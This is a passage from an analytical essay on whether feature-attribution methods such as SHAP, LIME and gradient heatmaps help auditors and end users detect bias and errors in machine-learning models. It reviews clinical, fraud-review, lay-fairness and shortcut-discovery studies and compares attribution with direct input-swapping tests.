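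That last improvement is partly built in, because MCal learns to preserve the original prediction on masked inputs, which is what sufficiency measures. MCal also learns to output "tumour" when the mask covers the tumour, so it could hide a drop that an auditor needs to see. The new scores also describe the adjusted model, so if the hospital runs the unadjusted one, the auditor has explained a slightly different system.

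### Explanations that fit one group worse than another

Errors like these can affect some groups more than others, which matters in a bias audit. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested methods that explain a model by fitting a simpler one to it, as LIME does, on data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice. It measured fidelity, meaning how well the simple model reproduces the original's outputs. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the overall average. Rebalancing the groups when fitting the explanations reduced the gaps but didn't remove them.

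They also prove how this distorts an audit. Write the explanation's output as the original model's output plus an error, $E(x) = B(x) + \varepsilon(x)$. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

$$\text{gap}_E - \text{gap}_B = \bar\varepsilon_1 - \bar\varepsilon_0$$

where each gap is group 1's mean output minus group 0's, and $\bar\varepsilon$ is the mean error in a group. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while its explanations imply 55% and 50%. The errors are −5 and +10 points, so a real gap of 20 points looks like a gap of 5. An auditor who judged the model by its explanations would miss most of the disparity.

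If the mean error were the same for each group, the gap between groups would be preserved, but the explanations could still be inaccurate because large errors in opposite directions can cancel within each group. Exact Shapley values add up to the correct total, but the division of that total between features can still be more accurate for one group than for another.

### Checking a score by changing the input

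All this suggests treating an attribution score as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such tests work for some questions. Suppose an auditor knows that a model's output can't change faster than its input, and wants to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by 0.01. Trying $n$ random values in that range produces no false alarms and finds the effect, if there is one, with probability at least $1 - 0.6^n$, which is 92% for five tries. For ten features that might act together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 tries. An auditor can easily run the first test, but she can't run the second on every possible combination of features, so she still needs some way to choose what to test.

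Before relying on a method to make that choice, she can train a model that must use a certain feature and check that the method highlights it, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. For a BERT classifier, running this test with a planted word would take an afternoon and show that the mean gradient is a bad choice. The test covers only the kinds of defect that someone thought to plant, so it offers little protection against unknown ones.

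The change to the input should match the question. If the auditor wants to know whether a comment filter treats gay and straight men differently, she should swap "gay" for "straight" instead of deleting either word. She also needs a control, such as swapping an unrelated word, to see how much the output changes after any edit. If swapping the suspected word changes the output no more than the control does, the model probably doesn't rely on that word despite its high score, at least in that text.

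Low scores also need checking when it would be a serious problem for the model to use the feature. The auditor has to change the feature together with anything that could stand in for it, such as postcode along with district. In the hotel review, removing either word alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

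## Whether attributions help auditors more than end users

An auditor can test a suspicious score by changing the input, but a doctor with a patient waiting usually can't. Some critics conclude that attribution is useful to auditors but not to doctors. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, make this case for medicine. They argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current methods are unlikely to win health workers' trust, make a model's decisions transparent or reduce bias, the benefits that supporters of explainable AI had hoped for. They think a heatmap can help people inspect the model as a whole but can't justify the diagnosis it accompanies. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* warns regulators of a related problem: many approved medical devices use black-box models, so a rule requiring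 explanations would in practice mean explanations added after the fact.

### One case against many

The argument that attributions help auditors more than end users is partly statistical, because auditors can examine many heatmaps from the same model. Suppose a tenth of pneumonia models are defective because they use bone density as a proxy for age. Heatmaps from a defective model highlight bone in 60% of X-rays, while those from a sound model do so in 30%, for no important reason. A doctor who sees one heatmap that highlights bone should raise her estimate that the model is defective from 10% to only 18%. An auditor who looks at 50 heatmaps should expect about 30 to highlight bone if the model is defective and 15 if it is sound, and a sound model would almost never produce 30 by chance.

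The doctor also has a different question to answer, which is whether this particular prediction is right. Let $a$ be the share of the model's predictions that are right, $r$ the share of right predictions that she follows, and $w$ the share of wrong ones that she follows. For a yes-or-no diagnosis,

$$\text{her accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

A useful explanation raises $r$, the rate at which a user accepts the model's correct predictions, or lowers $w$, the rate at which she accepts its wrong ones. An explanation that only makes the model more persuasive raises both. If both rise by $d$, her accuracy changes by $(2a-1)d$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy. If the model is right 85% of the time, a rise of 10 percentage points in both rates makes her 7 points more accurate, even though she is no better at spotting errors. If it is right 30% of the time, the same rise makes her 4 points less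 accurate. Experiments with good models therefore can't show whether an explanation helps people judge predictions unless the researchers look separately at the cases the model gets wrong.

Some health professionals also need a good deal of time to understand a model, according to *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*.

### Clinicians with a biased model

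In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a model is systematically wrong. They recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants for a randomised trial. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each clinician read nine short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They each saw six AI predictions.

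Clinicians were 4.4 points more accurate when they saw a sound model's predictions with explanations than when they worked without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not mitigate the harm. The explanations clearly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

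The 4.4-point gain is the difference between clinicians who had both a prediction and an explanation and clinicians who had neither, so much of it may come from the prediction. The result for the biased model is strong evidence for the critics' claim about end users, but it doesn't test their claim about auditors, because nobody in the trial was assigned to judge the model. An auditor would look for patterns across many cases, such as heatmaps that repeatedly highlight the bones of elderly patients.

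Other studies of clinicians have mostly had similar results. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 of them, of which 37 used attribution methods. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 reported a benefit, but these include studies in which most of the benefit came from the AI's prediction. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes of mind that the heatmaps prompted were wrong.

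In the one study that Ud Din and colleagues describe as a real-time deployment, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine COVID-19 work and did not change their diagnoses. In another study, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer were less accurate with more detailed explanations than with the simplest display. In an experiment outside the main review, covering 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numbers made the radiologists less likely to rely on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so a noisy attribution method can't be the reason.

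The review's evidence is uneven. Thirty-three of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rate about 60% of all 51 as having a high risk of bias. However, the negative results come disproportionately from the better studies.

### More confidence, about the same accuracy

Fraud analysts likewise have little time to judge each transaction. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, only five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, on card fraud, personal loans, home-equity credit, income and risk in pregnancy. Reviewers saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They then chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong.

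The team tested eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what replaces a missing feature. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are relative to no explanation, and clarity is relative to the average explanation.

| What replaces a missing feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The feature's mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
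| Any value in the range, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from other cases, drawn together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values from other cases, drawn one by one | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values likely given the known features | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with a chosen range of scores | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

With an odds ratio of 1.58, a reviewer who felt strongly confident in 40% of cases would feel that way in about 51%. No version reliably changed accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that the extra confidence could contribute to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice too readily. They also found that the usual technical measures, including deletion tests for faithfulness, did not predict which explanations people would find clear.

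The accuracy estimates are imprecise. For a reviewer who gets 75% of cases right unaided, the 95% interval for accuracy with the version that had the largest effect on confidence runs from about 67% to 81%, so that version could meaningfully help or harm accuracy. But four of the eight estimates are above 1 and four are below, so Shapley charts in general are unlikely to improve accuracy by much.

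### The dermatologists who did better

Dermatologists diagnosed melanoma slightly more accurately in one experiment when an AI explained its diagnosis. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 magnified images of skin, half showing melanomas and half harmless moles (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 2025). In the first round, they saw the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation. Average accuracy rose 2.8 points, from 79.9% to 82.7% ($p = 0.013$), or a little less than half an image per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

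These explanations went beyond heatmaps by naming a recognised sign of melanoma or of a harmless mole and outlining where it appeared. The team had trained the model to do this using dermatologists' annotations. The display showed only the explanation in which the model was most confident. An earlier study by Chanda and others displayed all the predicted signs, including doubtful ones, and found no significant gain in accuracy over AI without explanations.

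The round with explanations always came second, so practice or memory might account for some of the improvement. Chanda and colleagues think memory is an unlikely cause because doctors are poor at recognising scans they have seen before. In the on-site part of the study, which used the more precise eye tracker, 25 dermatologists went from 84.0% to 86.3%, but the gain was not significant.

Some of the improvement may also be due to persuasion. In the 753 cases in the eye-movement analysis, dermatologists agreed with the AI 85.5% of the time in the first round and 87.4% in the second. If the extra agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right, and the AI was as accurate as on its test images (86.5%), the formula above gives a gain of about 1.4 percentage points, half of what the team observed. The explanations also took effort. When dermatologists disagreed with the AI, their eyes stopped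 at an average of 22.7 points per image with an explanation and 19.6 without.

Even so, this careful study with practising specialists suggests that end users can benefit from explanations in their own vocabulary. It gives less support to raw attribution scores, which show only where a model's evidence lies and leave the doctor to work out what it means.

### Lay people judging a whole model

Anyone who rates a model's fairness is doing an auditor's job, regardless of training. Two recent studies had lay people rate fairness and got opposite results.

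"Trust junk" is explanatory material that raises trust in a model without telling people anything useful about it. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model to predict who would pass the American bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was still 93.7% accurate, because most candidates pass. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate.

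The 83 participants each judged eight candidates with the model's help and then rated the model. Everything they saw was true, but some groups saw more than others. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the system. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this plus the exam results of similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate's grades with other people's.

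People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information. On a scale from 1 to 7, the group with the least information rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9, and the other two groups rated it at 4.8. Twelve of the 28 people in the first group mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Nobody worked out that the model used only race and gender.

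This experiment isn't direct evidence against attribution, because Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature-importance scores. A faithful chart of those scores would have shown all the weight on race and gender, and might well have exposed the model at a glance. The experiment is a reason to be careful about what surrounds such a chart, since panels of accurate but irrelevant statistics can reassure people who are supposed to be looking for faults.

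Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* that attribution charts can also make people more suspicious. They surveyed 818 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, about a loan model that favoured men. Participants saw seven scenarios with charts of how each feature had affected the decision. One scenario paired a man and a woman who were identical except for sex and got different decisions. The researchers measured comprehension by asking participants what the model would decide and which features had pushed it towards that decision.

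Among the 438 people who saw one of six existing kinds of chart, those who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a modest correlation of −0.28. This is probably because people who understood the charts noticed the bias. When Kaufman and colleagues accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

They then ran three experiments to test cause and effect. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

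| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing explicit values on a chart that lacked them | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a busier chart instead of a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first two rows are encouraging for auditors, since people became warier when they could read the chart and more trusting when the model improved. In the third row, which resembles the trust-junk result, a busier chart made the same biased model look fairer, although people understood it almost as well.

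The task was easier than most audits because the model had only five inputs and the chart showed that sex was one of them. A bias that worked through postcode would be harder to recognise. Some participants also called the fairer model discriminatory merely because sex and age were listed as inputs. Participants trusted the model much more when they expected it to give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them. That effect was 1.26 standard deviations, larger than the effect of any chart, which is a good reason to choose auditors with no stake in the model's decisions.

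### Fairness warnings at the moment of decision

Attribution might help end users more if it warned them about bias directly. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tried this with 48 lay people who decided whether to grant parole. The team took criminal histories from the COMPAS data and copied each one across races and sexes so that no group was more likely to reoffend. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a bar chart showing how much each feature contributed to the AI's racial bias.

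The experiment used artificial recommendations, which were right half the time by design, and charts whose bias figures came from a random-number generator. It can therefore show whether a warning about bias changes people's behaviour, but not whether a real attribution would give the right warning.

For each participant, the team measured the size, but not the direction, of the gap in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates, and between decisions about men and women. The gaps shrank in each condition, and Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people fairer. But the number of decisions also rose, from 8 alone to 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and chance produces larger gaps in smaller samples. When participants decided alone, they made four decisions per race, so one extra mistake about one group changed the gap by 25 points. The table compares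 the reported gaps, in percentage points, with the average gap for an unbiased person with the participants' 60% accuracy.

| Condition | Decisions | Gap expected by chance | Reported gap, race | Reported gap, sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| With recommendation | 16 | 19 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| With recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 14 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

Chance alone would produce nearly the whole decline. The reported gaps are two or three points below chance with the charts and about two points below it without them. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

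They also report that, on average, 45% of parole refusals were correct when people decided alone and 63% were correct when people had the charts. But overall accuracy stayed near 60%. Half the candidates had reoffended, so at that accuracy more than half of all refusals must have been correct even when people decided alone. The 45% figure is probably that low because of how the average treats people who refused parole once or never.

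### How well auditors read scores

The critics' other claim, that people who inspect models can use attribution, has been tested less, and some of the results are discouraging. Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists, the people most likely to audit a model inside a company, over-trusted tools of this kind. Kaufman and colleagues also cite research in which practitioners misread charts from such tools and dismissed suspicious results.

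Auditors can average attribution scores over a whole dataset, and a Microsoft study examined how developers read such averages. Someone who misunderstands what the chart measures will make the same mistake about every feature, so averaging doesn't help them. Schuff and colleagues found in 2022 that readers misjudge how important highlighted words are, and that bar charts help.

The experiments with 54 testers of dog classifiers and six annotators of toxic comments put people in an auditor's role, and the results were also mixed. People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In a study described by Ud Din and colleagues, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an explanation.

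None of these studies gave auditors and end users the same model and attribution scores, then compared how much each group gained. The trust-junk experiment comes closest, because the same people judged individual candidates and then the model, but it did not include attribution scores. The claim that attribution helps auditors more therefore depends on comparing experiments that used different models, readers and measures.

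A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could give clinicians a biased X-ray model like the one in the hospital trial. Some would use it to diagnose single patients, and others would review 50 cases and decide whether a hospital should use the model. Half of each group would see heatmaps. If the critics are right, the heatmaps would improve the decisions about the model but not the diagnoses.

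The critics are probably right that attributions help auditors more than end users, but for a narrower reason than their position implies. Auditors have more cases to look at and can check what they think they have seen. There is little evidence that they also read a chart better than end users do.

### Conditions for a useful reading

Readers need explanations in terms they can check against their own knowledge. Radiologists looking for prostate lesions rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. Another group gave good ratings to interactive explanations built on clinical concepts and scored the scans more accurately with them. The groups had only ten and seven members, as Ud Din and colleagues point out, but the contrast fits the result for dermatologists.

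The display should be plain and explicit. In the loan study, average comprehension scores ranged from 41.2 with LIME's bar charts to 23.0 with Anchors' if-then rules, even though Kaufman and colleagues standardised the order and size of the feature effects across the charts. Readers understood bars with printed values better than charts that left them to infer a feature's influence. An auditor's report should probably also put general accuracy figures on a separate page from the attribution scores, so that the accuracy figures don't reassure people who are looking for a fault.

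Auditors should look at enough cases to distinguish a pattern from a coincidence, including pairs that differ only in the suspect trait. They should also write down in advance what would count as a problem. A data scientist who has already decided that highlights on bone are a reason to stop will find it harder to explain them away.

Attributions help end users if they make them better at rejecting wrong predictions. Only six of the 51 studies of clinicians measured this explicitly, and two of those found a benefit. Both used designs that made doctors compare alternatives, such as showing evidence for and against a diagnosis. Before a hospital gives its doctors heatmaps, it could run a trial that includes known errors and record how often doctors follow correct predictions and how often they follow wrong ones. If heatmaps raise both rates equally, the hospital should show the prediction alone.

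## Whether attributions add anything to direct testing

A critic can reasonably ask why an auditor should compute attribution scores at all when she can test for bias and errors directly. If she suspects that a comment filter is biased against gay men, she can swap "gay" for "straight" in a few thousand comments and measure how much the output changes. If she suspects that the filter makes more mistakes on comments about one group, she can have people label a sample and count the filter's mistakes. Both tests measure what she wants to know, and she would have to run one of them anyway before trusting a high attribution score.

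The study of sixteen attribution methods gives the critic some support, because none of the methods consistently ranked several models by unfairness as well as a direct measurement did.

### Reliance and unfairness overlap

The same study found a more encouraging correlation of up to 0.66 between reliance on a group word and individual unfairness. A critic can object that this correlation proves little because the two quantities are nearly the same. Reliance is roughly the effect of removing the word, and unfairness is the effect of swapping it.

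For occlusion with two groups, we can write the overlap down exactly. Let $x$ be a comment containing "gay", $x_\varnothing$ the comment without that word, and $x_s$ the comment with "straight" in its place:

$$f(x) - f(x_s) = \big[f(x) - f(x_\varnothing)\big] - \big[f(x_s) - f(x_\varnothing)\big]$$

The absolute value of the left side is the individual unfairness. The first bracket is the occlusion score for "gay", and the second is the score "straight" would get in the same position. In the toy toxicity model, unfairness and occlusion were both 0.55 because "straight" had no effect. If "straight" lowered the log-odds by 0.5, occlusion would still be 0.55, but unfairness would be 0.61. The two measures differ much only when the replacement word has a sizeable effect of its own.

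I think the objection is right about occlusion but overstated for gradients. A gradient is computed from the original comment alone, so nothing guarantees that it will match the effect of a swap, and often it didn't. The L2 norm of the gradient tracked unfairness much better than the mean of the same gradient. If the correlation were true by definition, both scores would correlate strongly with unfairness. But this shows only that some gradient scores can predict the effect of a swap, and an auditor who can run the swap doesn't need to predict its effect.

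The better reply is that gradients score every word with little computation and no written counterfactuals. One backward pass through the network scores all the words in a comment at once. Suppose the auditor has 100,000 comments of 50 words each. Deleting every word in turn would take 5 million runs of the model. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs and has to follow one, so the gradients for all the comments would take the equivalent of about 300,000 runs. Gradients also leave the comments unchanged, whereas replacing "Jewish" with "Muslim" in a comment about a synagogue produces an odd text that someone has to repair.

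Attribution loses this advantage, though, once the auditor knows which word to test. Swapping one group name for one other takes at most 100,000 extra runs, which is less computation than the gradients require, and it tests the word more directly. Attribution therefore helps mainly with words she hasn't thought of, such as "nitrous", which turned up among the top words for hate speech. Computing the gradients also requires access to the model's internals.

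### How many questions an outside auditor must ask

Direct tests need many queries when a feature affects only a few decisions. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how much explanations can reduce that number. A company keeps its model secret but answers each of an auditor's queries with a decision and, if the two have agreed on it, an explanation. The auditor wants to know whether changing one feature, such as sex, ever changes the decision.

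Without explanations, she can try random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of all pairs get different decisions, the chance that $n$ random pairs all miss the problem is $(1-\epsilon)^n$. To keep that chance below $\delta$ she needs about

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

pairs. If sex changes the decision in 1% of pairs and she accepts a 5% chance of missing it, she needs about 300.

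A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that would get the opposite decision. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, so the smallest change that reverses its decision is in the direction of the weights. The difference between the applicant and the counterfactual is therefore proportional to the weights, and one query is enough for the audit. If the counterfactual differs from the applicant in income but not in sex, then sex has a weight of zero.

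An anchor explanation is a region around the input in which nearly all inputs get the same decision. In the worst case an anchor is useless, because a truthful company could return a region that extends only away from the decision boundary. Typical anchors helped Yadav and colleagues, who used up to 30 points from each region as labelled examples without querying them. On census data, they needed fewer than half as many queries to estimate the weights equally well.

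These results concern counterfactuals, which are other inputs, and anchors, which are regions of the input space. Neither is an attribution score, so the results don't show that SHAP or gradients would reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. A gradient would also reveal a linear model's weights in one query, but few of the models that auditors worry about are linear.

The reduction in testing also depends on honest explanations. If the company gives correct decisions but may invent its explanations, the auditor has to check them. By the bound that Yadav and colleagues use, checking an anchor's stated precision to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,000 samples, while the direct test needed 300 pairs. Yadav and colleagues advise auditors who expect false explanations to use the direct test. Developers can also train models to show low attribution scores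 on sensitive features, so low scores do not prove that a model is fair.

### Simulated users

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, measured what explanations add by replacing the people in a user study with a machine-learning model. They trained this simulated user on the information a person would see, then tested how often it answered correctly on new cases. If it can't learn anything from an explanation, people probably can't either, but it isn't a substitute for people, who get tired and misread charts.

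In one test, Chen and colleagues went back to the dog-breed classifiers with wrong training labels. A simulated user that saw the photograph and the model's prediction detected the label errors with more than 95% accuracy. One that saw the photograph and a heatmap was 50% to 65% accurate, little better than guessing. An auditor already has the prediction and needs to know whether adding a heatmap would help, but Chen and colleagues didn't report a test with both.

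They made that comparison for a different bug. In census data, they replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, as a careless developer might when filling in missing values. The simulated user was given data on 1,000 people at a time, with the model's predictions, and had to detect whether the dataset had the bug. The team then gave plots of the same information to 80 crowd workers, 20 for each row of the table. A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its scores come from the model itself.

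| Information shown | Simulated user's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 67% | 41% |
| Prediction and LIME | 76% | 48% |
| Prediction and GAM scores | 100% | 64% |
| Prediction and SHAP | 100% | 67% |

Attribution clearly added something here, but only when the simulated user had scores for many people. With SHAP scores for a single person, the user was 63% accurate. A plot of the ages in the training data would also have shown a spike at 38, but someone would have had to think of plotting age.

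In a third task, people saw a furniture item's height, length and predicted price, and had to say whether a greater length would raise the price. They were right 69% of the time with LIME, 41% with SHAP and 49% with no explanation. An auditor with access to the model could get the right answer every time by increasing the length and reading off the new price.

### Finding shortcuts without attribution scores

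If attribution is mainly useful for finding cues that nobody has thought of, then its real competitor is another way of finding them. *UNMASK*, from August 2026, does this with a language model instead of attribution scores. Its main test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The procedure runs as follows:

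1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns that a classifier might exploit. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as "the sentences share more than two words". This gave 625 candidates.
2. **Clean up.** A second language model checks that the code matches its description and sends faulty rules back for repair. Merging duplicates left 172 rules.
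3. **Filter.** The rules run on all 5,000 pairs. A rule survives if it goes with one label significantly more often than chance on 70% of the data, and again on the other 30%. After some further filtering, the ten highest-scoring rules remain.
4. **Screen.** For each rule, the classifier must choose the associated label unusually often on pairs that fit the rule but have a different correct label.
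5. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrites pairs so that the rule no longer applies but the correct label stays the same. The rule's own code confirms the first condition, and the second language model checks the other. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the classifier counts as using the rule.

The edits confirmed nine of the ten rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the rules. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label when the rule applies with the odds when it doesn't.

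| Rule | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | implies | 3.5 | −15.0 | both |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 | both |
| "There" or "is" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradicts | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
| An absolute such as "all" in one sentence, a negative one such as "none" in the other | contradicts | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
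| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 | neither |

This comparison shows that a model doesn't necessarily use a correlation in its training data. BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same pairs, so every rule had the same odds ratio for both, yet BERT used three rules that RoBERTa didn't. A model can fail to use a predictive cue because the cue is rare, or because the model has learned a better one that usually appears alongside it. An auditor can't tell which has happened from statistics on the training data, and has to examine the model.

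*UNMASK* also cites the last rule in the table, which has the highest odds ratio, as a correlation that neither model uses. I find this less convincing because the average fall of 7.4 points was larger than for one of the confirmed rules, and the test had only 27 edited pairs, too few to detect an effect of that size reliably. It would be fairer to say that the rule was not confirmed than that the models don't use it.

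The results on film reviews have a similar problem. Rules such as "contains 'stupid' or 'crap'" predicted negative reviews well, but the edits confirmed none of the five rules tested on one dataset or the eight tested on another. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so they presumably replaced one negative word with another. That would show that the classifier doesn't depend on the word "crap" in particular, but not that it ignores negative words, which it should use to judge a review.

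The procedure did well at finding social bias. On a large set of online comments, six of its ten rules contained names of groups. These rules covered six of the eight identities that the dataset's annotators had marked, missing only "male" and "female", although the procedure never saw the annotations. The ten single words most associated with the labels were all insults and named none of the eight identities. A full run on the sentence pairs cost less than $10 in language-model fees.

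Still, the rules come from reading the data, so they can miss defects that arise in the model. A language model reading the posts would have no reason to suggest "nitrous", for example, because that problem probably came from the way BERT splits words. Some cues, such as a writing style, are hard to express as a rule. *UNMASK* compared its rules with single-word statistics and with unfiltered suggestions from a language model, but not with lists of high-scoring words from an attribution method. So we don't know whether rules or attributions find more real shortcuts for the same money.

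### Starting from the model's mistakes

An auditor with labels can also use slice discovery to find groups of examples (slices) on which the model does badly, without naming the groups first. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, group errors by the training examples behind them. They estimate how much a training example $z'$ affects the model's loss on a test example $z$:

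$$I(z', z) = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\mathsf T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The formula approximates how much the loss on $z$ would change if the developers removed $z'$ and retrained the model. If two misclassified test examples have similar influences from the whole training set, the model is, in a sense, wrong about both for the same reason. The team compresses each example's influences into about 100 numbers and groups the examples with an ordinary clustering algorithm.

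For a news classifier with 93% accuracy, nine of the 25 clusters contained more than 90% of the errors. One cluster held 45 business stories that the model had all classified as world news, perhaps because they named foreign countries. Another held 139 stories, mostly about technology companies, whose labels were arguably wrong. An overall error rate would not have distinguished the model's mistakes from labeling mistakes.

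They also planted a tag, a stripe or a blur in the training X-rays of one age group and left the test images clean. This is close to the test that heatmaps did badly on, because the auditor never sees the signal. In all three cases, the worst cluster consisted of patients from the affected age group, and about 80% of the training images most responsible for its errors carried the signal. But every training image from that age group carried it, so the method may only have found the age group. Calculating accuracy by age group would probably have revealed the same problem.

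Someone still has to work out what the examples in a slice have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this step with two earlier tools, Domino and PlaneSpot. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs in which a model often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a piece of broccoli. The students described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then found more photographs matching each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy for that object.

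| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. A description that fitted the photographs well was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two tools overall. For example, a tool might group photographs in which the model missed broccoli on pizza, even though the model detects most broccoli on pizza. Three students described each slice, and all three agreed only a quarter of the time.

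The clustering method of Wang, Adebayo and colleagues beat both tools on standard benchmarks, but this study didn't include it. Slices, like attribution scores, give people convincing patterns that they have to check on new data.

### Using scores to choose the tests

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that first finds the training examples that most influenced a prediction and then scores the words inside them. Suppose a classifier calls the harmless tweet "yo! that's sick" toxic. The most influential training tweets might include "shut up!", but the auditor would still have to guess which part of it mattered. If the exclamation mark scores highly, she can test whether adding or removing one changes the classifier's predictions.

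The combination can also reveal patterns that highlighting words in the test example can't. When every word of the second sentence in a pair also appears in the first, highlighting the shared words would highlight everything. The influential training pairs also contain words that aren't shared, so a high score on a shared word stands out. The top-scoring word was a shared one in 38% to 81% of cases, depending on the version of the method, compared with 17% for a word chosen at random.

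The last step of their procedure is a direct test. After using the scores to identify several odd words in a classifier of offensive tweets, they masked each one and counted how often the prediction changed. Masking "white" changed it in 33.3% of the tweets that contained the word, "you" in 13.6% and "!" in 7.6%. By comparison, masking a random word changed it in 1.8%.

In a user study, nine graduate students looked for words that the researchers had planted in film reviews as shortcuts. For each task, the students saw ten misclassified reviews and could type in their own texts to see how the model classified them.

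| Explanation shown | Planted words found | Texts tried per task |
|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 |
| Word scores on the misclassified review | 31.6% | 22.1 |
| Word scores on the influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 |

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether attribution helps people who can also test directly. Students who saw word scores ran three to four times as many tests and found far more of the shortcuts than students who saw whole training reviews, most of whom gave up early. The numbers are small, and each student saw a different kind of planted word with each explanation, so some of the difference may come from the words. The study also had no group that could run tests but saw no attribution, so it can't show how many of the planted words direct testing alone would have found.

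## Auditing generative language models with token attributions

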